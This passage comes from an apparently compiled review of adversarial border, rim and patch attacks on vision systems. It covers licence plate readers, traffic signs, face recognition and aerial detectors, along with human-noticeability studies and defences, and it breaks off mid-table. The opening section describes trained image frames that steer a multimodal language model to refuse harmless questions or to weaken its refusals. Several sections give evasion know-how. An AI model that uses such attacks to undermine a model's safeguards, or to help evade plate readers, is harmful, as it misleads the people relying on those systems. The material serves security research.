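Few researchers have tried border-only attacks on recent models. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) attacked multimodal language models. The only earlier border attacks they found were on image classifiers. The caption-band attack from the same year, described at the start, used a single strip and targeted detectors of AI-generated pictures.

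A language model has no fixed list of classes to push towards, so the training needs a different goal. Bissenali and colleagues recorded the model's internal signals on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that corresponds to refusing. They then trained a frame to shift the signals in that direction on any photograph, using 128 photographs and full access to the weights. A second term in the objective kept the other signals close to normal, because otherwise a frame could reduce the model's replies to nonsense or silence.

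With this frame around the picture, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused to answer most harmless questions about photographs. Its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 1.5% on one set of questions, from 69.6% to 8.6% on another, and from 59.6% to 0.2% on a third. The higher figures were measured with the same frame before it was trained, so having a border does not explain the drop. Other frames weakened the model's refusals or changed its tone.

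These frames are much wider than those for classifiers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the frame is 28 pixels wide on a 448 × 448 canvas and covers 23% of the image. But each colour value in it may differ by at most 32 levels from an ordinary-looking picture frame. By the equal-slopes estimate used earlier, this has the same influence as changing every value in the image by 7.5 levels, compared with about 8.6 for a full-strength 4-pixel frame around a classifier's input. By that rough measure, the wider frame spreads a similar amount of influence over a larger area. In tests on three models, halving the width, to 12.1% of the image, preserved about four fifths of the effect, although one model became easier to attack and two became harder.

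The frame's position was critical. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads the image in squares of 28 × 28 pixels, and the frame is exactly one square wide. When the researchers shifted a framed picture by two pixels, a frame meant to weaken refusals lost nearly all its effect. They had trained it to survive blur, noise and compression, but not shifts. The frame also happens to take up exactly 6.25% of each side, so the classifier recipe described above would crop it off entirely.

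Each frame works on the model used to make it. The researchers leave transfer between model families to future work, but they did find transfer within a family. A frame trained to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B give wrong answers also lowered accuracy by 21 to 39 percentage points on two models that other developers had adapted from it, one for coding and one for mathematics. An attacker who cannot obtain a company's own model may therefore still succeed if the company built it from a public one. Croce and colleagues' universal frames, however, never transferred between VGG and ResNet, which share no weights.

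## Can a border attack be carried out in front of a camera?

A frame around the edge of an image has no counterpart in a physical scene, because whoever aims the camera decides where the edge falls. Suppose a camera has a 60° field of view and produces a picture 224 pixels wide. To frame everything the camera sees at a distance of 10 metres, an attacker would need a square hoop about 11.5 metres on each side, made of material 21 cm wide to appear 4 pixels thick. If the camera turned by one degree, one side of the hoop would be completely out of view.

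Uploaded pictures and videos, the case Żołna and colleagues considered, avoid this problem because the attacker writes the frame into the file. A screenshot copies the frame without a lens, but it may also include the rest of the screen, in which case the frame is no longer at the edge. The edges of a fixed security camera's view always fall on the same stretch of wall or floor, so an attacker who knew the exact view could put a pattern there, though none of the studies below tried this.

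In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) sort physical attacks by whether the attacker alters the object, the camera or something between them. Most of the possible physical substitutes for an image frame are on the object or in its surroundings.

| Substitute for a frame | What the attacker must control | What it stays fixed to |
|---|---|---|
| Ring or rim around a sign or licence plate | The object's outline, or a strip just outside it | The object |
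| Border of a poster or screen | The printed or displayed picture | The poster or screen |
| Spectacle frames | The wearer's face | The face |
| Strips on the ground around a car | The parking place | The ground |
| Marks on the lens | The camera | The image |

Only marks on the lens stay in the same place in the image when the camera moves.

### Rims and rings around an object

Many systems find an object and crop it out for a second model to process. The edge of the crop follows the object, so a pattern around the object can end up at the edge of the second model's input. Such a pattern is the closest physical equivalent of an image frame.

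Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked fast-alpr, an open-source licence plate reader, with full access to its weights. Its detector draws a box around the plate, and another model reads the characters inside the box. A tight box would cut off anything around the plate, so they trained the rim to make the detector draw a larger one. If $O$ is the overlap between the detector's box and the rectangle that encloses the rim, and $C$ is the detector's confidence, this part of the training minimises

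$$L_{\text{det}} = -\frac{O}{C}.$$

The value falls when the box covers more of the rim or when the detector's confidence that it has found a plate is lower. A second term pushes the reading model towards the wrong text. In training, the rim's outer edges were 1.6 times as long as the plate's, so the rim would fill 61% of a box that covered all of it. A 4-pixel frame fills 7% of an image.

The rim reduced correct readings by 72.5% when pasted digitally into photographs of the car. When printed and mounted behind the plate, it reduced them by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. The photographs were taken from up to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, and the viewing angle made little difference. The printed rim may have been less effective because it measured only 16.8 by 8.4 inches, 1.4 times the length and height of a standard US plate (12 by 6 inches).

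The rim backfired at night with a camera flash, and correct readings rose by 35%. The plate reflected the flash strongly but the paper did not. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest that the rim helped the detector find the plate, whose bright characters were then easy to read.

The experiment covers one car, one plate and one reader, and has no plain or randomly coloured rim for comparison. Such a control may matter, because even a weaker design had a large effect in a digital test. A rim trained without a smoothness penalty allowed nearly twice as many correct readings as the full design, but still prevented about 45% of the readings that the system would normally get right. Any busy pattern around a plate may produce some of that effect. The researchers chose a rim mainly for legal reasons, arguing that Texas law permits a border that leaves the whole plate visible.

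Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put a ring along the outline of a traffic sign, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring's width was 4% of the picture's shorter side, about 5 pixels in their 128 × 128 pictures. They printed whole altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the model used to make the rings, and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. All four models had recognised the unaltered prints.

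These rates probably overstate how well the attack works, because the team printed the examples that had transferred best in digital tests. Part of the ring also lies outside the sign's outline. Printing the whole picture on paper gave that part a surface, but on a real sign it would need a backing. Success fell with distance, and this is likely to be a serious problem for a thin ring, because when a sign is 30 pixels wide in the camera's picture, a ring of this width is only about one pixel wide.

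Similarly, a border around a poster or a picture on a screen would lie at the edge of the model's input only if software cropped the photograph to the poster or screen. With a looser crop, the border would be a ring inside the input, and its position would change whenever the camera moved.

### Spectacle frames

The best-known wearable attack uses spectacle frames that Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed to fool face recognition (*Accessorize to a Crime*, 2016). The wearer can try to avoid recognition or pass for a chosen person. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the team printed the front of the frames on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and attached it to real spectacles. They began with a solid colour such as yellow, adjusted it using gradients, and favoured smooth patterns that tolerated small movements of the spectacles on the face.

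Face recognition software commonly shifts, rotates and resizes each face to a standard position before identifying it. This keeps the spectacles in roughly the same part of the model's input even when the wearer moves, so the attacker gets much of the benefit of a fixed border around the image without controlling the camera.

After alignment, the spectacles cover about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 picture, almost the same area as a 4-pixel image frame. But they cross the middle of the face, so their success is evidence that patches on the object work, rather than borders. Later designs listed in *Face De-Identification* (2026) include fabric masks and medical bandages, which also lie on the face.

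The physical evidence for wearable attacks is also limited. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) examined how researchers had tested adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear on people, and concluded that the methods were inadequate to support general claims.

### Marks on the lens

An attacker who can touch the camera can place a pattern that stays fixed in the image whatever the camera looks at. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and put it over the lens. A dot this close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a large translucent blur. They modelled each blur as a mixture of the original pixel $x$ and the dot's colour $\gamma$:

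$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_{\max}\,e^{-(\rho^2/r^2)^{\beta}} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance from the dot's centre, $r$ is its effective radius, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it fades. With $\alpha_{\max}=0.3$ and $\beta=1$, the dot supplies 30% of the colour at its centre and 11% at distance $r$.

To find out which blurs were possible, the team photographed the same scene with and without each of 50 printed dots. They then searched for the best dot positions and colours, using only ten colours they knew they could print. Each physical sticker had six dots and was meant to make the classifier mistake one kind of object for another, such as a keyboard for a computer mouse.

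They filmed 1,000 frames for each of five combinations of object and target. On average, ResNet-50 chose the target class in 53% of frames and the correct class in 27%. This is good evidence that a lens attack can survive changes of angle and distance, but weaker evidence of how often such attacks would work in general, because neighbouring frames are very similar and the five videos show only three kinds of object. The published results also include no videos filmed through a clean lens or through randomly placed dots.

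The dots were not confined to the edge of the image, and the optics make a thin frame on the lens impractical. A dot printed with a radius of 0.025 inches had a radius of about 40 pixels in the image. Below a certain printed size, shrinking a dot makes it fainter in the image but no smaller. A narrow line near the rim of the lens would presumably also become a broad, faint band. *AdvRain* (2023), which imitates raindrops on the lens, describes the same restriction to blurry marks.

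### Patches on, around and beside a car

Woo and Lee's aerial study gives the most direct comparison between covering an object and surrounding it. Besides the roof patch and the three surrounding strips described earlier, they tried two strips on the car's left and right. They adapted the YOLOv3 detector to find cars from above and made all the patches with white-box access to it.

Their main measure, the average objectness reduction rate, uses the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. If this score is $s_k$ for car $k$ without a patch and $\hat s_k$ with one, the rate is

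$$\text{AORR} = \text{average over cars of } \frac{s_k-\hat s_k}{s_k}.$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 is a reduction of 90%. The table gives the digital results for patches trained without simulated weather, along with the detection score, mAP. Without a patch, mAP was 56.22%. The random patches were untrained but had the same shapes and positions as the trained ones.

| Placement | AORR, trained | AORR, random | mAP, trained | mAP, random |
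|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| On both sides | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

Surrounding a car is the strongest digital attack when measured by confidence, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more than the surrounding strips did. Random patterns also lowered mAP considerably, especially on the roof, so part of the damage comes from covering the car or changing the scene around it.

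For real cars, Woo and Lee use the objectness score ratio (OSR), because nobody can film exactly the same view with and without a printed patch. OSR is the average objectness score over all frames with the patch divided by the average over all frames without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack, and 0.25 means the detector's average confidence was a quarter of its level without the patch.

The physical figures in their 2026 paper, including the side-street results described earlier, come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which the 2026 paper credits for the table. The printed patches were therefore not the ones behind the digital results above. But Du and colleagues found the same reversal with their own patches. Their surrounding strips reduced confidence by 81.4% digitally, compared with 71.2% for the roof patch,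 but did worse than the roof patch once printed.

They tested the printed strips only twice, on the two stationary cars mentioned earlier. The roof patch's results varied widely between places, and in a car park its OSR for a white car in sunlight was 0.746, almost the same as the strips' weaker result of 0.748. Two comparisons on one street can't show which placement is generally better, and nobody tested a printed version of the two-sided design.

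Woo and Lee note that the roof patch stays in view and moves with the car. Staying in view might explain the difference in these two comparisons, since the camera looked down from a tenth-floor balcony and a car can hide part of a strip on its far side. Moving with the car cannot explain it, because both cars were stationary.

Ground strips do have a practical advantage, as Du and colleagues point out, because the driver can park inside the pattern without altering the car. But the protection ends when the car drives away. Liu and colleagues' tabletop patch, described earlier, was also tied to one place.

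Both teams also trained patches with simulated weather, but this did not reliably help. Woo and Lee's program left each image unchanged or made it brighter, darker, snowy, rainy, foggy or autumnal, with equal probability. As described earlier, the results were mixed, even on test images with the same effects. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without simulated weather, so the effect of this training on a real rainy day is unknown.

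### Does a border help an attack survive a camera?

The evidence does not suggest that placing a pattern at a border helps it survive a camera. Rims and rings can work when software crops to the object, but neither study compared them with a compact patch of the same area. The car experiment compared the two placements, and the compact patch did better despite having about half the area.

Compact patches also have a geometric advantage. A 4-pixel frame around a 224-pixel picture has the same area as a square 59 pixels wide. If the camera records the picture at a quarter of that size, the frame is one pixel wide, while the square is still about 15 pixels wide and can keep some coarse shapes. A border's advantages are that it leaves the object uncovered and may be easier to install.

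Kurakin and colleagues' method for photographing printed pictures crops every picture at its exact edges, so a printed frame would stay at the edge of the model's input. This would allow a direct test. Researchers could print the same photographs with three patterns of nearly equal area: a 4-pixel frame, a 59-pixel square near a corner, and a 16-pixel strip along one edge. The strip would help separate the effect of being at the edge from the effect of being thin.

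Researchers should train all three patterns against the same model, with the same goal, training pictures and simulated camera changes, and include a random-colour control for each. They would photograph the prints from several distances and compare how much of their digital success the patterns lose. Repeating the analysis with looser crops would show whether a frame still works when it no longer lies exactly at the image edge. They would need about 400 independent pictures for each pattern to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%.

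## Do people notice patches and borders?

People easily notice ordinary patches, and in one test they also spotted most of the faint ones. They miss some patches that an attacker has tuned to the limits of human vision. There is less evidence about borders. The claim that people overlook them is based mainly on eye-tracking studies of ordinary photographs and on image-quality scores, neither of which measures whether people notice an altered border.

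### A faint border that widens until the answer changes

Alrasheedi and Zhong designed their border attack to be imperceptible. Their program starts with a strip one pixel wide around the edge of the picture and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the whole picture, then set it to zero everywhere except in the strip.
2. Change every value in the strip by a fixed amount, in the direction that makes the correct class less likely.
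3. Repeat up to 15 times, stopping if the model's answer changes.
4. If the answer has not changed, go back to the original picture, widen the strip by one pixel and start again.

For convolutional networks, each step changes a value by 10 levels out of 255 at width 1. The step shrinks by a quarter each time the strip widens, until it reaches its minimum of 3 levels at width 6. If an attack succeeds early but scores poorly for image quality, the program tries a wider, fainter strip.

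| Width of strip | Share of a 224 × 224 picture | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 8.7% | 55.8% |
| 10 pixels | 17.1% | 81.6% |
| 20 pixels | 32.5% | 95.2% |
| 30 pixels | 46.4% | 97.5% |
| 40 pixels | 58.7% | 98.7% |

The averages cover six convolutional networks and two transformers. One transformer, trained on 200 classes, failed on about 99% of pictures with strips less than 5 pixels wide. Without it, average success at width 5 would be about 50%.

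The program does not limit the total change to a pixel. Over 15 steps, changes of 3 levels per step can add up to 45 levels, and changes of 10 levels per step in the narrowest strip can add up to 150. Alrasheedi and Zhong chose the 15-step limit because it seemed to keep the change imperceptible, but they did not test this on people. They argue that people rarely look at the edge of a picture and that the altered pictures score well on a standard measure of image quality.

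### Do people ignore the edges of a picture?

People look mostly at the middle of pictures, a tendency called centre bias. In *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look*, Judd, Ehinger and colleagues tracked the eyes of 15 viewers who looked at 1,003 photographs for three seconds each. The central 11% of the picture received 40% of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and the central 25% received 70%. In a 224-pixel picture, the central quarter is a square 112 pixels wide, and a 20-pixel border begins 36 pixels outside it, so many of the remaining fixations would also miss the border.

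Viewers in such experiments usually sit in front of a picture in the middle of a screen, so the bias could have been towards the middle of the screen rather than the picture. In *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025) tested this by showing 360 of the same photographs at different places on a large screen. Their 20 viewers looked towards the middle of the picture wherever it appeared. By the second fixation after viewers began their first eye movement towards the picture, the average horizontal position was within half a degree of the picture's centre, though individual fixations varied much more.

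The bias towards the centre also scales with the size of the picture. *No robust evidence for an effect of head-movement propensity on central bias* reports an experiment in which people viewed 84 images at two sizes. Halving the size roughly halved the typical distance of their gaze from the centre (a ratio of 0.494). This suits a border attack, because a border that takes up a fixed share of the picture should get about the same share of attention on a phone as on a larger screen.

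People can notice something without looking straight at it. In Mairon and Ben-Shahar's experiment, each picture was 13.7° wide as seen by the viewer, so a 20-pixel border would have begun 5.6° from the picture's centre. Vision is less sharp there, which may hide faint noise, but people can still easily see a strip of bright colours. But people may also see less than they think. *Demystifying visual awareness* describes how people feel that they see a whole scene in rich detail but can report surprisingly little when asked about it. We can't tell from fixation counts which of these effects is stronger for a border.

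Centre bias also depends on time and content. According to *Task-dependence in scene perception*, it is strongest when a picture first appears and levels off after a few seconds. *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016) reports that making viewers wait before their first eye movement reduced it. A moderator checking a picture for tampering has more time and a reason to look at the edges.

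People may look at the middle partly because photographers put their subjects there, although *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images* notes that earlier studies disagree about how much this matters. If people look at the middle because interesting things are there, an eye-catching frame could draw their gaze outwards. Text attracts the gaze, since 11% of the fixations that Judd and colleagues recorded landed on it. The caption band that Budhkar and colleagues altered is at the edge of the picture, but viewers would look there to read the caption.

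### Why a confined change scores well on PSNR

Alrasheedi and Zhong's second argument uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which engineers use to measure how much compression or interference has degraded an image. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over every value in the picture:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}} .$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a smaller average change. If every value changes by 3 levels, the MSE is 9 and the PSNR is 38.6 dB. If the same change affects only 17% of the pixels, the MSE falls to 1.53 and the PSNR rises to 46.3 dB. The altered pixels still change by 3 levels, but the unchanged ones lower the average. Confining a change of fixed strength to a share $a$ of the picture raises the PSNR by $-10\log_{10}a$ decibels.

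An attacker can therefore change a small region much more without lowering the score. A strip that covers 17% of the picture can change by 7.3 levels and still score 38.6 dB. A strip one pixel wide can change by 22.5 levels, which might appear as a thin line around the picture.

The same effect appears in Alrasheedi and Zhong's results. The table gives their figures for VGG16, and the last column gives the PSNR calculated from the listed MSE.

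| Attack on VGG16 | MSE | Listed PSNR | PSNR implied by the MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on the whole picture | 19.4 | 36.26 dB | 35.3 dB |
| Faint border | 8.14 | 39.79 dB | 39.0 dB |
| Visible patch, 50 × 50 | 595.4 | 38.86 dB | 20.4 dB |
| Visible frame, width 5 | 1,039.9 | 40.01 dB | 18.0 dB |

The faint border scores about 3.5 dB better than noise spread over the whole picture, but its altered pixels may have changed more. If the border covered 17% of the picture, an MSE of 8.14 would mean a typical change of 6.9 levels within it, compared with 4.4 levels for the noise.

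The listed PSNR values for the patch and the frame cannot be right. The average of many PSNR values differs slightly from the PSNR of the average error, but the 22 dB gap between the last two columns is far too large for that to explain. The frame started as random colours written over the picture's edge, and its MSE corresponds to a typical change of 109 levels within the frame. Random colours would produce about that much change, so the MSE is believable and the mistake must be in the 40 dB value. Perhaps the program measured PSNR against the picture with the random frame already in place.

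The mistake makes Alrasheedi and Zhong's method look worse than it is. They report that the visible frame scored better than their faint border on the two VGG networks, but going by the errors, the frame is about 21 dB worse. As expected, the faint border is much closer to the original than a frame of random colours is. It is still unknown whether a person would notice the faint border.

### Structural similarity and a border that matches the picture

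The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to be closer to human judgement. It compares small windows of the original picture $x$ with the same windows of the altered picture $y$. The usual formula for one window is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)} .$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightness of the two windows, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and unrelated patterns score close to 0. The picture's score is the average over all windows.

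In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a border attack that tries to preserve the look of the original border. It borrows from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture with the colours and textures of another. One term in the attack's training pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and a second penalises differences between the features that a neural network computes for the original and altered borders. The border's pixels can therefore change as long as its texture stays similar.

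Their pictures had an SSIM 8.8% higher than those of the best earlier border attack. An increase of that size could take a score from 0.80 to 0.87. The higher score is good evidence that style matching keeps the picture closer to the original, but people may still notice the border in a picture with a high score.

Averaging also inflates SSIM when the altered area is small, as it does with PSNR. Ji and colleagues compared their ring around traffic signs with a 24 × 24 version of Brown and colleagues' patch, which covers 3.5% of a 128 × 128 picture. Even if SSIM were zero throughout the patch and 1 everywhere else, the picture would score about 0.965. The measured score was 0.959. The ring was colour-matched to blend in, but it scored only 0.929 because it covers more of the picture, so SSIM ranks it as more noticeable than the garish patch.

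A simple remedy is to calculate the score only inside the altered region. *IAP* does this for several patches on ImageNet photographs. Brown and colleagues' patch scored no more than 0.01, noise capped at 16 levels scored about 0.8, and the "invisible" patch scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Comparing borders this way would be more informative than scoring the whole picture.

### A patch tuned to human vision

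*IAP* also tested its patches on people. The attack begins by looking for a place where the model is easy to influence and the eye is not very sensitive. People notice changes less in busy textures than on smooth surfaces, so the method gives each pixel a sensitivity

$$\text{Sens} = \frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the pixel differs from its neighbours and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A pixel in grass has a low sensitivity and one in clear sky a high one. During training, a penalty multiplies each change by the sensitivity of its pixel. Each step also scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which makes the pixel lighter or darker but preserves its basic colour.

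The patches measured 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the picture, and made four networks label it "toaster" more than 99% of the time. The researchers made each patch for a single photograph, with full access to the model.

In the human test, 28 people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered. Half the pairs used the new patches and half used ordinary gradient noise in a square, with each value changed by at most 16 levels. Participants could say that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked the altered picture in 94.5% of pairs with ordinary noise, but in only 4.2% of pairs with the new patches.

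Most participants spotted a patch with a cap of 16 levels, which is strong evidence that capping pixel changes does not make a patch imperceptible. The 4.2% is harder to interpret because participants could answer "both clean" when unsure. If they had been forced to choose between left and right, guessing alone would have made them correct half the time. The low figure shows that they generally saw nothing they were willing to point to, but a forced choice might reveal some ability to tell the pictures apart.

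A faint border is at a disadvantage because it can't be moved to a busy texture. The edge of a photograph often shows sky, a wall or a blurred background, where noise is easiest to see. The border's changes may also be smaller than those in the capped patches, so the 94.5% figure does not directly apply to borders. Repeating the four-way test with borders would be a better way to check whether people notice them than measuring PSNR or SSIM.

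### Patches disguised as ordinary things

An attacker can disguise a patch instead of hiding it. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that resembled graffiti, but these worked less well in the laboratory than their abstract stickers. Brown and colleagues started from an innocuous design and limited how far each colour could differ from the original.

That limit explains why the disguised patch needed about 3.5 times the area of the undisguised one. The equal-slopes estimate implies that a patch whose values can change by only $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ times the area of an unlimited patch to have the same influence. A ratio of 3.5 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.14, or 36 levels out of 255.

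Other attacks are designed from the start to look ordinary. *The Unseen Adversaries* mentions patches that look like QR codes, which people are used to seeing and cannot read by eye. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black or white stickers, placed at the same position on every street sign. These stickers have no strange pattern to arouse suspicion, but they give the attacker fewer ways to influence the model.

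The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes "naturalistic" patches, made with an image generator trained to produce realistic pictures. The attacker typically adjusts the numbers fed into the generator instead of the pixels it produces, so every candidate looks more or less like a real picture, such as a dog or a flower. The attacker then searches these candidates for one that disrupts the detector. There are far fewer of them than there are possible patterns, which may be why the natural-looking patch in Yan and colleagues' comparison was much weaker than the cardboard design.

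Ji and colleagues matched their ring's colours to those of the sign. They measured colour difference in a system designed so that equal distances look about equally different, and penalised the ring only when its average colour was more than 12 units from that of the surrounding area. By the scale they cite, differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable, so the ring is meant to be inconspicuous rather than invisible. They also matched its texture to the background. They judged the result only by image-quality scores and left tests on people for later.

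### How natural do disguised attacks look?

Few designers of "natural" attacks have tested whether people find them natural. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which their designers described as natural or stealthy. The designers ran no experiment to support this description for 11 of the 20, and they ran tests with people for only five.

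Li and colleagues then ran their own test with cars in a driving simulator. They applied five published attacks to the cars' surfaces and compared them with clean cars and cars with harmless painted designs. They varied the distance, angle, lighting and background to produce 2,688 images. The 126 participants viewed images for 2.5 seconds each while a device tracked their eyes, then rated how natural each one looked on a five-point scale. At least ten people rated each image.

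The most natural attack averaged 2.77, while the clean cars averaged 3.93. The clean cars probably fell short of 5 because the images came from a simulator, so the gap between the two scores is more useful than either score alone. The attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and choosing the best viewing conditions raised ratings by up to 34.73%. Some attacks swapped places in the ranking when the angle or distance changed, so a study that shows only one view of each attack can misidentify the most natural one.

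People also rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the car. This suggests that odd patterns attract people's gaze, in which case centre bias would do less to hide a conspicuous border. But this is only a correlation, and people may look longer at something because they already find it strange.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) disguises attacks on traffic signs as the damage that real signs pick up over time. Its 32 participants, aged 23 to 35, rated the altered signs nearly as natural as real ones. More severe damage fooled the model more often but also made the signs less similar to the originals, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM).

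*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 people which sign they saw in each image and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The first question checks whether the image counts as an attack, since it is hard to say that the model has been fooled when most people give the same answer. For example, an earlier method, in a version that included the word "STOP", produced images that 68% of participants took for stop signs. The second question avoids the word "adversarial" so that participants aren't prompted to look for an attack.

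### Can people tell what the machine sees?

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people could guess a model's wrong answers. One of its eight experiments used 22 LaVAN pictures, each with a small, clearly visible patch in the bottom right corner. The model had classified each picture as the attacker's target class with more than 75% confidence.

The researchers told participants that a machine had looked at the pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers. For each picture, participants chose between the machine's answer and a label taken at random from the other pictures in the set. Five ordinary photographs illustrated each option. When the model had called a subway train a milk can, for instance, participants saw five milk cans beside five examples of something else. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of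 195.

They report that 87% of the participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, and that all 22 pictures had above-chance agreement. The 87% is the share of participants who beat chance, not the share of correct answers. If "above chance" means at least 12 correct out of 22, about 42% of people would reach it by guessing, and an average accuracy of roughly 64% would raise that to 87%. The result for the pictures is harder to explain by luck, since guessing would put all 22 above one half less than one time in a million.

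LaVAN's patches therefore contain some features that people can connect with the target class, as Karmon and colleagues had suggested. Zhou and Firestone go further and propose that any visible attack that is robust and transfers between models will tend to resemble its target class. They doubt that people could connect faint noise over a whole picture with its target class.

The experiment did not test whether people notice patches. Participants knew that something about each picture had misled a machine, and they chose between only two labels. A passer-by has neither clue, and may notice a colourful sticker beside a banana at once without thinking of a toaster, let alone an attack.

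### Does it matter if nobody is looking?

An attacker has no reason to hide a change from people if nobody inspects the pictures that reach the model. In Gilmer and colleagues' stolen-phone example, only the thief sees what goes in front of the camera. Żołna and colleagues' video uploader also has little reason to hide a frame, because viewers would put up with a visible one. Even if a moderator looked, hiding the frame would not help much, because the forbidden video itself would be reason enough to remove it.

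A road sign is different because people see it before the attack has done its work and continue to see it afterwards. Ji and colleagues argue that a physical patch may stay in place for a long time, so it has to avoid suspicion throughout. A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. If each passer-by reports the sign with probability $q$, and they act independently, the chance that nobody among $n$ passers-by reports it is

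$$(1-q)^n .$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, the chance is 37% after 1,000 people and 0.7% after 5,000. A disguise that reduced $q$ to 0.01% would raise the chance after 5,000 people to 61%. The real value of $q$ is unknown, and it may be tiny for a sticker that looks like other stickers on street signs. A naturalness rating does not measure $q$, because people can find a sign odd and still drive on.

Some systems run under human supervision. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) attacked software that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The researchers showed participants pictures and videos of the attacks and asked whether they noticed anything that would make them take control. More than 75% noticed the most visible kind of patch, while fainter versions were almost invisible unless participants zoomed in. But for printed patches,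 the takeover rate was 80%. Participants knew to look for problems, so ordinary drivers would probably react less often. Still, the result shows that a patch that fools the model can fail if the driver intervenes.

The answer also depends on whether an inspector could catch the deception without noticing the patch. Budhkar and colleagues' caption-band attack makes AI-generated pictures pass as real photographs. A moderator may be unable to tell that a convincing picture is synthetic, so a band of visible noise could be the only clue. The attacker therefore benefits here from keeping the border faint.

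## How well do defences hold against patches and borders?

Most defences work against patches that weren't designed to evade them, but many fail once the attacker takes them into account. Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, but the proof covers only some pictures. For PatchCleanser, a well-known certified defence, it covers about 62% of ImageNet photographs when the patch takes up 2% of the picture. Most defences handle the shape of a frame poorly, but a frame always sits in the same place, so cropping can remove it.

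### Why training on faint noise may not help

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ measures its error, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In $\ell_\infty$ training, $S$ contains only faint changes, for example up to 4/255 per value. A full-strength patch lies outside $S$, so the model never meets one.

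Training on faint noise may still give some protection against patches. In the linear approximation, faint noise moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. If training has limited this movement to 1 point at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the sizes add up to about 64. Training limits this total but not how much of it is in one place. By the earlier estimate, a patch moves the score by half the sum of the sizes of the slopes beneath it. A patch covering 5% of the picture would therefore move the score by 1.6 points if the slopes were evenly spread, but by 8 points if a quarter of the total lay beneath it.

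*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested $\ell_\infty$ training against the spectacle frames and stop-sign stickers described earlier. The training was ineffective in some settings and only somewhat effective in others.

### PBCAT: training on patches and faint noise together

Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, trained object detectors on both kinds of change at once. For each training picture, their method does the following:

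1. Choose a square at a random place inside each object's box, leaving about half the objects without one.
2. Divide the square into 64 tiles and keep the 32 with the steepest slopes.
3. Change the pixels in those tiles by up to 64/255, and every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255, in the direction that increases the detector's error.
4. Update the detector's weights on the altered picture.

The square moves around because a detector could otherwise learn to work out an object's box from the position of the patch.

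The researchers tested three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch is the design that Thys and colleagues printed on cardboard. AdvTexture covers a whole outfit with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers one with camouflage. The attacker always had full access to the defended detector. The table gives the detector's average precision for people under each attack, so higher numbers mean a better defence.

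| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Faint noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
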